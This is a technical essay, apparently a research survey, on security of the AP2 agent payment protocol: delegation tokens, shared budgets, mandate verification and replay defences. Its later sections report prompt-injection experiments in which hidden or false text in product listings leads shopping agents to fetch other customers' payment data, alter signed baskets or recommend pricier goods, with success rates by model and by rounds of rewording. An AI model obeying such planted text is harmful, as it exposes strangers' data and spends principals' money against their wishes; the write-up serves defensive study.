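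A principal might not want the coordinator to pass on any authority, but AP2 has no constraint that can forbid it. *AgentCap* has rules for which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, allows at most five levels of delegation and requires the principal to sign for every new sub-agent. This gives the principal much more control, but the coordinator can't add a sub-agent while the principal is unavailable to sign.

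### Five ways to pass authority on

Engineers were working on how to delegate authority between programs long before AI agents made purchases. Two properties matter most for a purchasing chain. An agent should be able to narrow its authority without asking the issuer, so that it can involve a sub-agent at any time, and the verifier should be able to see the whole chain, so that it can confirm that the principal's limits still apply. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that the service at the end of a chain must be able to verify the entire path back to the user, not just the agent making the request.

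**Macaroons**, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens to which any holder can add conditions. The issuer starts with a secret key k and computes a tag from it using HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message:

t₀ = HMAC(k, token identifier)

To limit a sub-agent to $200, the coordinator uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "at most $200")

The first agent passes on the identifier, the condition and t₁, but keeps t₀. The sub-agent can add more conditions in the same way, but it can't remove the $200 limit without t₀. A verifier that has k repeats the calculation from the start and compares the final tags.

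This is quick and needs no contact with the issuer. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) points out the drawback that every verifier must hold the secret key. A hotel that could check a $600 macaroon could also create one for $6,000. The verifier sees all the conditions, but the tags don't identify who added them, which makes a macaroon weak evidence in a dispute.

**UCAN** (User-Controlled Authorization Networks) uses public-key signatures instead. An agent signs a document that names the next agent's public key, lists what that agent may do and refers to the earlier document that gave the signer its authority. A verifier follows these references back to the owner of the resource and checks each signature. An agent can therefore delegate without involving the issuer, and no verifier needs a secret that would let it forge a token. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* notes that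 generic standards such as macaroons and UCAN leave each deployment to decide who may receive a token and how to prevent replay.

OAuth is the standard that lets an app use someone's online account without their password. In **OAuth token exchange**, the coordinator sends its token to a central authorisation server and asks for another one for the sub-agent, and the server can issue one with fewer permissions. The coordinator can't narrow the token itself, as *AIP* (2026) notes of OAuth generally.

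The new token can list the agents that acted earlier, but the server writes that list, and the standard treats the earlier entries as informational only. IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), a draft extension, says token exchange doesn't define how to maintain a verifiable chain over several handoffs. An advantage of the central server is that it can refuse a handoff and record every token it issues.

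AP2 uses a draft format called **Delegate SD-JWT** to attach a closed mandate to an open one. The format also allows longer chains (Oliver, 2026). The coordinator signs a new set of conditions that includes the sub-agent's public key, and the sub-agent can do the same for another agent. Nobody has to contact the issuer. The verifier receives every link, although agents can hide individual values, such as the names of other permitted hotels.

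The coordinator chooses whether the sub-agent can withhold any of the values the coordinator has revealed. Each new link contains a hash of the previous one. If that hash also covers the revealed values, the sub-agent must show all of them to every verifier. If it covers only the signed part, the sub-agent can leave some out, which is better for privacy.

The weakness is that a sub-agent's mandate is hard to cancel. A bank can publish a list of withdrawn credentials, but an individual has no easy way to tell every seller that a mandate is no longer valid. Oliver suggests short expiry times and tight limits on use. The draft would also let a signer add a visible condition that restricts further delegation, so AP2 could adopt such a condition without changing the format. The draft's first version was due to expire on 23 October 2026.

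**South and colleagues' delegation credentials** (2025) extend OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a competing protocol, describes them as agent-specific credentials with permissions written in natural language. It also says such extensions don't guarantee that authority narrows at each stage of a longer chain.

| Method | Can an agent narrow its authority without asking the issuer? | Does the verifier see the whole chain? |
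|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | Yes | It sees every condition, but not who added it |
| UCAN | Yes | Yes |
| OAuth token exchange | No | It may see a list of earlier agents, but can't verify each handoff |
| Delegate SD-JWT | Yes | Yes, apart from any hidden values |
| South and colleagues' credentials | Narrowing isn't guaranteed over several agents | It can trace the agent to its user, but later handoffs depend on the deployment |

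Several drafts from 2026 would add features to OAuth that token exchange lacks. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) lets an agent create a token offline with equal or narrower authority, within limits on lifetime and the number of handoffs. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has each agent sign the next token with its own key, so the service can check each handoff in order. Asor's draft does much the same with existing web formats.

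These designs have a lot in common, but they aren't a standard yet. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the approach a shared intuition among a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

The extra signatures don't seem to be a serious obstacle. In *AIP*'s implementation, each handoff added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking accounted for 0.086% of the total delay in a system with several agents. The implementation also rejected all 600 attacks in its tests. Delegate SD-JWT is the natural choice for AP2 because verifiers already need it for unattended purchases.

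### Three sub-agents and one $600 limit

Narrowing limits what each sub-agent can do, but not what they do in total. Suppose the principal's mandate has a limit of $600, and the coordinator gives each of the three sub-agents a mandate with the same limit. If each makes one purchase, they can spend $1,800 between them, and every chain is valid. The coordinator can still use its own mandate, which would raise the possible total to $2,400.

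Giving each of three sub-agents a $200 limit keeps the total within $600 if each mandate works only once, but it can also block a purchase that the total budget would cover. If the best options for a trip are a coach for $150, a dinner for $150 and a room for $260, the room exceeds its $200 limit even though the whole trip would cost only $560.

| Arrangement | Most the three sub-agents can spend | Purchases of $150, $150 and $260 |
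|---|---|---|
| A $600 limit for each sub-agent | $1,800 | All pass |
| A $200 limit for each sub-agent | $600 | The $260 room fails |
| One shared total of $600 | $600 | All pass |

The coordinator could wait for the coach and dinner receipts, then sign a new $260 mandate for the hotel sub-agent. But if the old $200 mandate is still valid, that sub-agent can spend $460, and the trip could cost $760. Before signing the new mandate, the coordinator has to wait for the old one to expire or make sure verifiers will refuse it.

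Splitting the money also doesn't stop a hostile coordinator from signing ten $200 mandates instead of three. Each would be narrower than the principal's mandate, and a verifier that checked one chain at a time wouldn't detect the other nine.

Someone outside the agents has to keep track of the remaining budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that narrower tokens can't do this alone, because two sub-agents can hold equally narrow permissions when there is only enough money left for one of them. The paper also notes that *AIP*'s spending limit applies to each token separately and isn't a running balance.

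AP2's budget constraint could provide the shared total. The credential provider would have to record each payment under the principal's mandate, which appears in all three chains. If it kept a separate total for each sub-agent's mandate, the sub-agents could still spend $1,800 between them. It would also have to check the balance and deduct the payment in a single step. Otherwise, two requests for $350 could arrive together and both be approved against the same $600. *Beyond the Mandate* rates the risk of one authorisation being reused at 6.7 out of 10 when several agents can present it at once, and 6.3 for a single agent.

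Describing the goods is harder, because a line-items constraint with separate entries for the coach, dinner and room requires all three in one order. The principal could instead write one entry that accepts any one of the three products, and allow repeated purchases, but then three hotel rooms at $200 each would also satisfy the mandate. The coordinator can prevent this by limiting each sub-agent to one product, though that restriction doesn't bind the coordinator.

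#### Telling the agents the balance is not enough

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) tested several ways of protecting a shared budget, using computer commands in place of money. Teams of agents had to complete a task with no more than 20 commands between them. Heng ran each arrangement only five times, but the differences were large.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| The agents manage the budget themselves | 5 of 5 |
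| The agents can see the current count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Each agent has a fixed share, 14 for one and 6 for the other | 0 of 5 |

Showing the count reduced the median from 70 commands to 29, which was still well over 20. A coordinator that writes "we have $300 left" in each brief should therefore not expect the sub-agents to stay within that amount.

The software also has to count the right quantity. In an earlier trial, Heng's spending control tracked a different quantity from the one used to score the task, and the control had no effect. A credential provider could have a similar problem if the sub-agents used more than one wallet, because it would see only the payments made through its own wallet.

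The fixed shares did at least as well as the shared total at completing the task, although the two arrangements weren't fully comparable. Fixed shares also help when agents lose contact with each other. Zhu and Wang prove that when parts of a system can't communicate, they can all keep spending safely only if each already has money that no other part can use.

#### Moving unused money

*Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, subtracts any budget an agent gives a sub-agent from the agent's own allowance, so the two can't spend the same money. In version 0.0.3, an agent could increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative amount. The developers fixed this in the next version.

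*AESP* combines individual limits with a common total. It reserves each sub-agent's limit from the parent's remaining budget and also deducts every payment from that budget.

Reallocating a sub-agent's money can cause overspending if a payment's outcome is unclear. Suppose each of three sub-agents has $200. The hotel sub-agent sends a $200 payment but never receives a reply, so the coordinator treats the payment as failed and gives the $200 to the dinner sub-agent. The coach sub-agent spends $200, the dinner sub-agent spends $400, and then the hotel payment goes through after all, bringing the trip's cost to $800, which is $200 more than the three sub-agents were originally given.

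Zhu and Wang's solution keeps the $200 reserved until the payment service confirms what happened. If nobody can find out, the system permanently treats the money as spent. Their method stayed within the budget in all the crashes, repeated messages and network failures they tested. However, a lost reply can leave unspent money unavailable.

For the Las Vegas trip, a sensible arrangement would be a shared total of $600, enforced by the credential provider, and a limit of $300 for each sub-agent. All three purchases would pass, and a sub-agent that went wrong could waste at most half the money. If AP2's budget constraint isn't available, the coordinator can keep the only usable mandate and use conventional code to track the total before signing each purchase.

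### What narrower limits don't cover

Each sub-agent still works from a brief that the coordinator writes. Suppose the principal asked for a quiet room within walking distance of the arena, and the coordinator writes "find a room near the arena". The signed chain authorises the hotel sub-agent to spend $300 at certain hotels but contains nothing about noise or walking distance, so a room above a nightclub three miles away can pass verification. The survey of authorisation systems describes the action at the end of such a chain as authenticated but "semantically detached" from the original authorisation.

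Sending the sub-agent the principal's exact words along with the mandate would help, for the same reason that access to the original problem helped later stages in the relay experiments. But those words may include private details that a hotel sub-agent run by another firm doesn't need.

*SentinelAgent* (2026), designed for US government systems, puts a natural-language statement of intent in each signed delegation token, alongside the permitted actions. An investigator could compare the statements from successive handoffs to find where the "walking distance" requirement disappeared. But the coordinator's paraphrase could still be wrong, and AP2's deterministic verifiers couldn't check whether a particular room fits that paraphrase.

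Some sub-agents don't need to pay for anything. The survey gives the example of an agent that only summarises documents and so shouldn't inherit permission to change them. Similarly, a sub-agent that compares hotel reviews shouldn't have a mandate. If a malicious review misleads it, it makes a bad recommendation, which the coordinator or the principal can still reject.

Separate purchases can each be permitted and still add up to something the principal didn't want. The coach sub-agent might book Friday while the hotel sub-agent books Saturday. Or both might make nonrefundable bookings, only for the concert to sell out before a ticket is bought, leaving the principal with a $560 trip and no ticket. AP2's constraints can limit a payment and tie it to an order, but they can't make the hotel booking depend on whether the ticket purchase succeeded.

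Heng found a similar problem in a very different task, matching terms across databases. When separate agents each handled one pair of databases, their combined results contained hidden contradictions in 9 of 40 cases. Checking each pair again caught none, but checking the whole set caught all nine. For the trip, this suggests checking the coach, hotel and concert bookings together, because each sub-agent's purchase may look fine on its own.

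The situation can also change while a sub-agent is working. In Heng's simulated customer service tasks, a fact sometimes changed after an agent had read it but before the agent acted. Conventional checks let the agent act on the old information in all ten such runs, because the action broke no rule. A system that recorded what the agent had read, and checked that it was still current, prevented the error in all ten. A hotel sub-agent has the same problem if the concert moves to another night while it is comparing rooms.

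*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes recording earlier actions across the whole chain and setting limits on, for example, cost and the number of irreversible actions. A limit on irreversible actions could stop the sub-agents from making several nonrefundable bookings at once. It wouldn't detect that the coach and hotel were for different days unless someone had also written a rule about matching dates.

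A simpler safeguard is to have the sub-agents find baskets without buying them. Conventional code can compare the dates and the total, and if there is time, the principal can approve the complete plan. Otherwise, the coordinator can buy the concert tickets first and sign the sub-agents' mandates only after the receipt arrives. The order of purchases then depends on the coordinator, so the code that controls its key should not sign those mandates without the ticket receipt.

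## Checking a purchase against the mandate

AP2's documentation contains all four mandates for one unattended purchase, the pair of gold trainers at $199. The open Checkout Mandate permits buying only the trainers, in a women's size 9, and only from Demo Merchant. The open Payment Mandate permits paying that seller up to $200. Both expire after an hour and name the same agent key.

### One purchase, three verifiers

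The credential provider goes first. It receives the open and closed Payment Mandates and confirms that:

1. the signature on the open mandate is valid and comes from an agent firm the provider trusts
2. the open mandate hasn't expired
3. the signature on the closed mandate fits the agent key named in the open one
4. the closed mandate contains the hash of this open mandate
5. Demo Merchant, the payee, is on the list of permitted payees
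6. the payment is in US dollars, and 19,900 cents lies between the minimum of 0 and the maximum of 20,000.

It then issues a payment token. The agent takes the token and the two Checkout Mandates to the seller, which repeats the first four checks on them and adds three of its own:

- The hash in the closed mandate matches the hash of the seller's latest signed checkout.
- The seller is on the list of permitted sellers.
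- The basket contains one pair of the permitted trainers and nothing else.

Finally, the payment processor checks two links between the documents. The checkout hash it gets from the seller must match the one in the closed Payment Mandate, and the hash of the open Checkout Mandate must match the one in the open Payment Mandate.

This last link is also a constraint in the open Payment Mandate. AP2 requires the credential provider to test every constraint, but the provider can't test this one because the agent doesn't send it the Checkout Mandates. In the example flow, the payment processor makes the comparison instead. A credential provider that followed the general rule strictly would refuse the purchase of the trainers, so AP2 should make the exception explicit.

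### Changing one value at a time

Each row below changes one thing about the purchase and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Check that fails | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raises the ceiling to 30,000 cents after signing | Signature on the open Payment Mandate | Credential provider |
| A thief signs the closed mandates with another key | Agent key | Credential provider |
| The agent waits 61 minutes | Expiry | Credential provider |
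| The trainers cost $201 | Amount range | Credential provider |
| The payment goes to another firm | Permitted payees | Credential provider |
| The trainers are a size 8 | Line items | Seller |
| The basket also contains $1 laces | Line items | Seller |
| The seller alters the checkout after the agent has signed | Checkout hash | Seller |
| The agent uses the token for a different order | Checkout hash in the Payment Mandate | Payment processor |
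| The checkout offers no returns, where the sample offers 30 days | None | Nobody |

The laces bring the total to exactly $200, so the payment still passes the amount test and only the seller can detect the extra item. The returns policy is part of the checkout, so it is fixed once the agent signs, but no constraint limits what the policy can be.

A hash check can also fail for a harmless reason: two systems may store the same order with its fields in a different sequence, which gives a different hash. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* therefore requires software to put the checkout into a standard form before signing or checking it. Software must also keep any fields it doesn't recognise, because dropping one makes a genuine signature fail. Under the same rules, the seller confirms that the checkout inside the mandate has its own valid signature and that the items and totals match the current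 session.

AP2's verification rules don't require anyone to compare the amount in the Payment Mandate with the checkout total. Suppose the agent writes 19,900 cents ($199) in the Payment Mandate for a $250 checkout. The credential provider sees nothing wrong, but the seller will notice that it is $51 short. If the checkout total is $150 instead, the seller receives $49 too much. It is still the party best placed to notice, but it has a reason to ignore the error. A payment processor could catch both errors if it received the checkout total along with the checkout hash.

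### Who sees the goods

| Party | What it sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The basket, the permitted product and its own place on the list of sellers | The $200 ceiling, unless it can read the payment token |
| Credential provider | The amount, the payee, the card and the ceiling | The goods, which appear only as a hash |
| Payment processor | The Payment Mandates and the hashes that link them to the order | The goods, unless the seller shares the order |

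The exception for the seller matters because the token can contain the Payment Mandates, and the seller passes the token to the processor. AP2's sample mandates are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who holds one can read it. This does little harm when the purchase is a single pair of trainers, because the seller has already fixed its price by then. With a monthly order, though, the seller would learn how far it could raise the price next time. The credential provider can prevent this by encrypting the token's contents.

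The hash hides the purchase details from the credential provider only if it is hard to guess. UCP points out that AP2 v0.2 contradicts itself on how to ensure this. One page requires a signature method that adds fresh randomness to the checkout, while another accepts any method if the checkout already contains enough unpredictable data. One firm could therefore accept a seller's signature that another refuses, even though both have read AP2 correctly.

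The division protects the principal's privacy but weakens the check on the goods, because until there is a dispute, the conditions on the goods are enforced by the seller, who gains from the sale. Suppose planted text leads the agent to put a size 8 in the basket, and the seller has too many size 8s in stock. If the seller skips the line-items check, the credential provider still sees $199 going to a permitted payee, and the payment goes through.

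The seller takes a risk by cheating. It has signed a checkout for a size 8, and the principal's side holds a mandate for a size 9, so the mismatch is easy to prove later. Sellers also dislike returns. For these reasons most sellers will probably run the check, but nothing here stops the payment if a seller skips it.

*Beyond the Mandate* lists as a security requirement that each verifier perform its own checks and not rely on another party's word. That doesn't help with the trainers, because under AP2 only the seller checks the goods against the mandate. Jiang and colleagues likewise trust a wallet only for the terms it explicitly authenticates, here the amount and the payee but not the size. The seller may have another firm do its check, such as its payment processor. This could help a little, since a processor with thousands of clients has less to gain from one sale, but the seller still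 chooses and pays the processor.

The conventional code that guards the agent key, or the credential provider, could do the check instead. The code can test the basket before signing, as it already can to prevent double spending. The credential provider could test it if the agent shared the Checkout Mandates. AP2 leaves that sharing to separate agreements between the firms, and it would let the provider see what the principal buys. That loss of privacy seems hard to justify for returnable trainers and easier to justify for nonrefundable tickets at $990.

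### What an agent can safely hide

Each list in the shoe example has only one entry, so the agent has to reveal everything. With a longer list of permitted sellers, the agent can hide all but the one it is buying from, because AP2 only requires the seller to be among the revealed entries.

This is safe for a simple reason. Let L be the list the principal signed and R the part the agent reveals. Every revealed entry must match a digest in the signed mandate, so R contains nothing that isn't in L. A seller s passes if

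s ∈ R, and since R ⊆ L, it follows that s ∈ L.

Hiding entries can therefore make a permitted seller fail, but it can't make any other seller pass.

The same reasoning applies to the acceptable products within a line-items entry, but not to the entries themselves. If the principal ordered shoes and socks, and the agent could hide the sock entry, a basket with only the shoes would pass. Hiding quantities would cause the same problem. AP2's schema avoids this by letting the agent hide only the list of acceptable products in each entry.

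A list of forbidden sellers would be unsafe. AP2 doesn't define one, but it lets anyone add new constraint types, and "any shop except this one" is an obvious candidate. The test would be s ∉ R. An agent could buy from the forbidden shop by hiding that shop's entry, because R would no longer contain it and the purchase would pass with every signature intact. A list of ingredients that a food order must not contain would fail in the same way. Hiding entries is safe only if revealing fewer of them can never allow a purchase that the full list would forbid.

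A verifier can't tell whether an unopened digest hides a prohibition, because AP2 allows the trusted surface to add decoy digests that look the same. Decoys stand for nothing and disguise how long a list is. Anyone who defines a new constraint has to specify which of its fields an agent may hide, and a "forbidden sellers" constraint should not allow any to be hidden.

Developers need to take similar care with whole constraints. In AP2's samples, the constraints, the agent key and the expiry time all sit in one disclosure, so an agent can't leave out the $200 ceiling without also leaving out the key it needs. If a developer gave every constraint its own disclosure, a hostile agent could omit the ceiling and keep the rest.

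Hiding values in a mandate can also block a legitimate purchase. The open Payment Mandate contains a hash that ties it to the open Checkout Mandate, and the closed Checkout Mandate also identifies its parent by a hash. These hashes match in the shoe example, where the agent reveals everything. But the delegation format AP2 uses allows the parent's hash to either include or exclude the revealed values. If it includes them, showing only one shop out of three changes the hash, so it no longer matches the one in the Payment Mandate. Firms need to agree that both hashes cover the same data, whatever the agent reveals.

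### When a check fails

AP2's *Agent Authorization* defines four errors.

| Error | Example | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid credential | The signature is forged | Nothing, because the error is final |
| Invalid mandate | The trainers cost $201 | Nothing, because the error is final |
| Unresolved constraint | The mandate requires vegan materials, and the seller's software doesn't know that constraint | The principal can return and approve the basket |
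| Mandates not supported | The seller doesn't use mandates | The principal can use an ordinary checkout |

A final error ends the current attempt, but the agent may be able to try again. If the trainers drop from $201 to $195 within the hour, the agent can sign a new closed mandate under the same open one, since it has a receipt for the rejection.

The seller can't ignore the vegan requirement, because an unknown constraint counts as failed. If the principal returns and approves the basket, no verifier tests that requirement, so the principal has to check whether the trainers are vegan.

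AP2 doesn't require a seller to prove that it couldn't test a constraint. A seller could return this error to get the principal's attention and offer a more expensive pair. The principal can refuse, but has lost the convenience of delegating. Falling back to an ordinary checkout is riskier because it removes the mandate altogether. UCP doesn't allow that fallback in sessions that use its AP2 extension.

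Checking a purchase against a mandate enforces only the constraints the mandate contains. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* found that, in the code published with version 0.2, the sample agent for attended purchases sets no constraints. The tests in AP2's developer kit also expect an empty list of constraints to produce no violations. This is reasonable when the principal approves the final basket, but a developer who adapted that sample for unattended purchases could create a mandate that allows almost any purchase. The sample agent for unattended purchases does set a ceiling and a list of payees. A cautious credential provider could refuse any open Payment Mandate without a ceiling, although AP2 doesn't call for this.

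### Receipts and second purchases

A verifier must return a signed receipt whether it accepts or rejects a mandate. The receipt contains the hash of the corresponding closed mandate, so an agent can't present the rejection of one purchase as the rejection of another. If the purchase succeeds, the Checkout Receipt also has an order number. The Payment Receipt always has a payment number, and after a success it can include confirmation numbers from the payment processor and the card network. The credential provider gets a copy of the Payment Receipt but not of the Checkout Receipt.

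Receipts determine when an agent may use an open mandate again. While the agent is waiting for a receipt, it must not present the mandate a second time. After a successful purchase, it is supposed to reduce what the mandate still allows, which often means retiring it. The mandate for the trainers has no recurrence constraint, so the agent should retire it after buying one pair.

As with the concert tickets, a hostile agent could break this rule and buy two pairs, because AP2 doesn't require the payment firms to refuse the second purchase. AP2 does require developers to protect receipts from the agent's language model, so that planted text can't lead the model to invent a rejection. *Beyond the Mandate* sets a stricter standard for verifiers, which lets an open mandate support several purchases only if it has recurrence and budget constraints that allow them.

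To meet that standard, the credential provider has to record which open mandates the agent has already used, much as it would for a budget that sub-agents share. It should identify each mandate by a hash of only the signed part. If the hash also covered the revealed values, an agent with several permitted payees could reveal a different selection each time, and the provider would mistake the same mandate for a new one. The record also has to cover every wallet the agent could use. The sample mandate doesn't restrict the card, so an agent with access to two wallets could buy one pair through each. Adding AP2's constraint on payment methods would prevent this.

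The rule can also prevent an honest agent from completing a purchase. If a receipt gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the purchase succeeded or was rejected, and AP2 makes no exception that would let it sign a new one. The limited-edition trainers might sell out while it waits. Resending the same closed mandate is safer than signing another, provided the verifier recognises the repeat.

### Replayed mandates

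A replay is a second use of the same closed mandate. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen by accident, when software keeps retrying a payment, or through an attacker who copies a mandate from a debugging log. The eBay researchers studied AP2 before version 0.2 and found that the protocol didn't require verifiers to accept a mandate only once, or to confirm at the time of payment that the mandate had reached the intended seller.

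Their remedy is a checking service that stands between the agents and the seller or payment firm. For each request, the service does the following:

1. It checks the signature and rejects any mandate older than a set window, such as 60 seconds.
2. It computes a hash from details such as the task, the agent, the seller and the permitted action, and compares this with a hash inside the signed mandate.
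3. It looks up the mandate's single-use number, called a nonce, and rejects the request if the number is already on record. Otherwise it records the number.

The service does the lookup and the recording in one step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass. It reads the hash and the nonce from inside the mandate, so whoever creates the mandate has to include them, although Lan and colleagues present the service as compatible with existing mandates.

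In simulations, checking only the signature and expiry stopped none of the attacks. Adding the nonce stopped mandates from being repeated in the same context, while the context hash only stopped them from being redirected to another one. Together, the nonce and context hash stopped every attack without rejecting any legitimate request. The design nearly guarantees this result, since the simpler verifier could not recognise a replay.

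The cost figures are more informative. At 10,000 requests per second, a check took about 3.7 milliseconds on average in the detailed breakdown (the paper's headline figure is 3.8):

| Part of the check | Time |
|---|---|
| Signature | 2.5 ms |
| Context hash | 0.2 ms |
| Nonce | 1.0 ms |

Any verifier has to check the signature anyway, so the extra protection costs about 1.2 milliseconds. That is negligible for a purchase.

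The memory estimate calls for more caution. Lan and colleagues report a peak of about 12 megabytes, even with a 300-second window, but each test lasted only 10 seconds, too short to fill that window. At 10,000 requests per second, a test produces 100,000 nonces, which take about 120 bytes each. At the same rate, a full 60-second window would need about 72 megabytes, and a full hour about 4.3 gigabytes. A payment firm with that much traffic can provide either amount.

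In version 0.2, the closed mandates in the shoe example do have a nonce and an intended recipient. But they name the recipients only as "merchant" and "credential-provider", which doesn't distinguish one wallet from another. Real mandates should identify the particular firm.

The sample closed mandates also have no expiry time of their own. A verifier therefore has to store each nonce until the open mandate expires, or refuse closed mandates older than, say, a minute. If an open mandate for concert tickets lasts for weeks, the age limit requires less storage.

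To prevent double spending, the credential provider needs to record used open mandates as well as nonces, because a hostile agent can put a new nonce in each closed mandate it signs. Neither record helps if planted text misleads the agent into signing a single, valid purchase of the wrong thing.

Lan and colleagues' service rejects a repeated mandate, which could lead to a duplicate purchase under AP2's receipt rule. Suppose the payment for the trainers succeeds but the receipt gets lost, and the agent sends the same mandate again. If the verifier replies with a rejection receipt, an honest agent may conclude that the purchase failed and buy a second pair. The verifier should resend the original receipt instead.

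## Testing whether a validly signed purchase is the wanted one

Verifiers check a purchase against the mandate the principal signed. To find out whether the purchase is also what the principal wanted, researchers have to give an agent a known request, expose it to misleading material and see what it buys. Two 2026 studies did this for AP2, and a third catalogued the ways an AP2 system could go wrong.

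### From a product ranking to a signed basket

In the first experiment, a small one reported in *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system on the AP2 model, with four agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every trial used the same request, for a pair of basketball shoes to wear outdoors. Ten trials had ordinary listings, ten had instructions hidden in one product's description, and ten had a malicious user trying to get another customer's data.

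The agent never put an irrelevant product first with ordinary listings, but with the hidden instructions it put the planted product first in all ten trials. In six of those trials, this ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences, such as a preferred brand. The malicious user obtained another customer's data in two of ten trials, and the agent made a partial attempt to fetch it in three more.

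Ten trials give only a rough idea of the true rates. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 100% for ten successes out of ten, and from 6% to 51% for two out of ten. The shoe result also measures only the order in which products were listed. The user still had to approve a basket and could have picked the second product.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* tests further along the chain, using 1,544 scenarios. There are 390 attacks, 1,050 honest purchases for measuring false alarms, and 104 tests of additional false claims in listings. The researchers ran AP2's published version 0.2 code unchanged. The attacker is a registered seller who writes misleading text in its own listings, while the buyer, shopping agent and wallet are honest. *Poisoned Mandates*, a poster by Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera at the DEF CON security conference, also attacks AP2's sample code through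 a single product-description field.

The main results come from Google's small Flash-Lite models, which AP2's sample agents use by default.

| Attack | What the listing does | What counts as a success | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet lookup ("Vault Whisper") | Tells the agent to fetch another customer's payment methods | The agent queries the wallet for someone other than the buyer | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
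| Altered basket ("Branded Whisper") | Tells the agent to change the order | The signed basket has an item that wasn't on display, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| False claim ("Selection Whisper") | Gives a false reason to prefer a more expensive product | The agent recommends that product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

The false-claim figure comes from a newer model, so it doesn't show that false claims work better than altered baskets. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model used for the other two attacks, false claims succeeded only 23.3% of the time.

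The three rates also measure different events. A wallet query can expose a stranger's card details before any basket exists. An altered basket is already a signed record of the wrong order. The buyer may still reject a recommendation.

Finally, the wallet and basket rates come from the last of three rounds of rewording. Over those rounds, the wallet attack succeeded in 32%, 60% and 90% of trials, and the basket attack in 14%, 34% and 56%. The model and the scoring stayed the same. The final rates therefore estimate what a persistent attacker can achieve, and a typical dishonest listing would probably succeed less often.

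### A false claim that leaves every record consistent

Suppose the principal asks for running shoes, and a seller has two suitable pairs, one at $80 and one at $150. The listing falsely states that the $80 pair is discontinued and that the $150 pair replaces it. An agent that believes this has a good reason to choose the $150 pair.

The seller then signs a checkout for the $150 pair at its displayed price. The hashes match, the money goes to the right firm and the total is correct. If the mandate allows either pair and has a ceiling of at least $150, the purchase also meets every constraint. The only false statement is in the listing, which isn't part of any signed record.

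Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text doesn't prevent this, because the listing contains no instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%), but accepted a false claim in 9 of 32 (28%). The two sets of scenarios differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. An agent also can't ignore claims about stock, since many are true and it needs them to avoid ordering unavailable goods. It has to check them, but the seller is often the only source.

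A principal who is present sees the price before signing. But the trusted surface shows the chosen basket, not the products the agent passed over, so the principal may not know that an $80 pair was available. The experiments had no human buyers, so they don't show how many people would have noticed.

The researchers also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the strongest version of the claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials, but when the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12. It never did so when the page showed the same two products without the false claim.

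A more expensive version of the assistant did little better, accepting the claim and recommending the wrong product in 11 of 13 trials on the same page. In one of the two refusals, it correctly identified the claim as a test of its resistance to prompt injection. The samples are small, and the assistant was giving advice, not buying through AP2. Still, shopping agents get their product information from pages they fetch, so a filter on what users type gives them little protection.

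### Which models resisted

The researchers ran the false-claim test on 17 Google models, one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

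All 17 Google models accepted between 23.3% and 73.3% of the stock claims, and the larger models were no safer than the smaller ones. Claude Opus 5 usually declined to recommend the unfamiliar product, asked the seller about availability or suggested a third option. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also resisted, accepting 3.1% of the claims in a smaller set of 32 scenarios. So a model can learn that stock claims need checking, but most of those tested hadn't.

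A model's resistance to one attack is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted 67% of false claims, but in a separate wallet-lookup test with 20 trials per model, it made the improper query only 5% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku showed roughly the opposite pattern, accepting 30% of false claims but making the improper query 85% of the time. A firm that tested only one kind of attack could easily choose the wrong model.

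Mistakes in testing can also make a model look safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first appeared to reject every false claim, because a length limit cut off its replies before they named a product and the test counted these unfinished replies as refusals.

The problem also occurs outside AP2. On two other systems for connecting agents, the false claim succeeded in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials. Without the claim, the agent chose the more expensive product in none of 30 trials on either system. Any protocol that lets an agent read a seller's text and choose for the buyer is vulnerable to such claims. AP2 can't solve this by relying on a model that resists them, because each firm chooses its own model.

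### Threats beyond the product listing

A misleading listing is only one way to get a valid signature on a bad purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* lists 48 threats to AP2 v0.2 and considers which of them apply to five designs:

- one agent for the buyer and one for the seller
- the same, with a separate tool server on each side
- a team of sub-agents on each side
- a marketplace that stands in front of several sellers
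- one tool server that the buyer's and seller's agents share.

Each threat gets a score out of 10 for each design it affects:

score = 0.97 × (C + A) / 2

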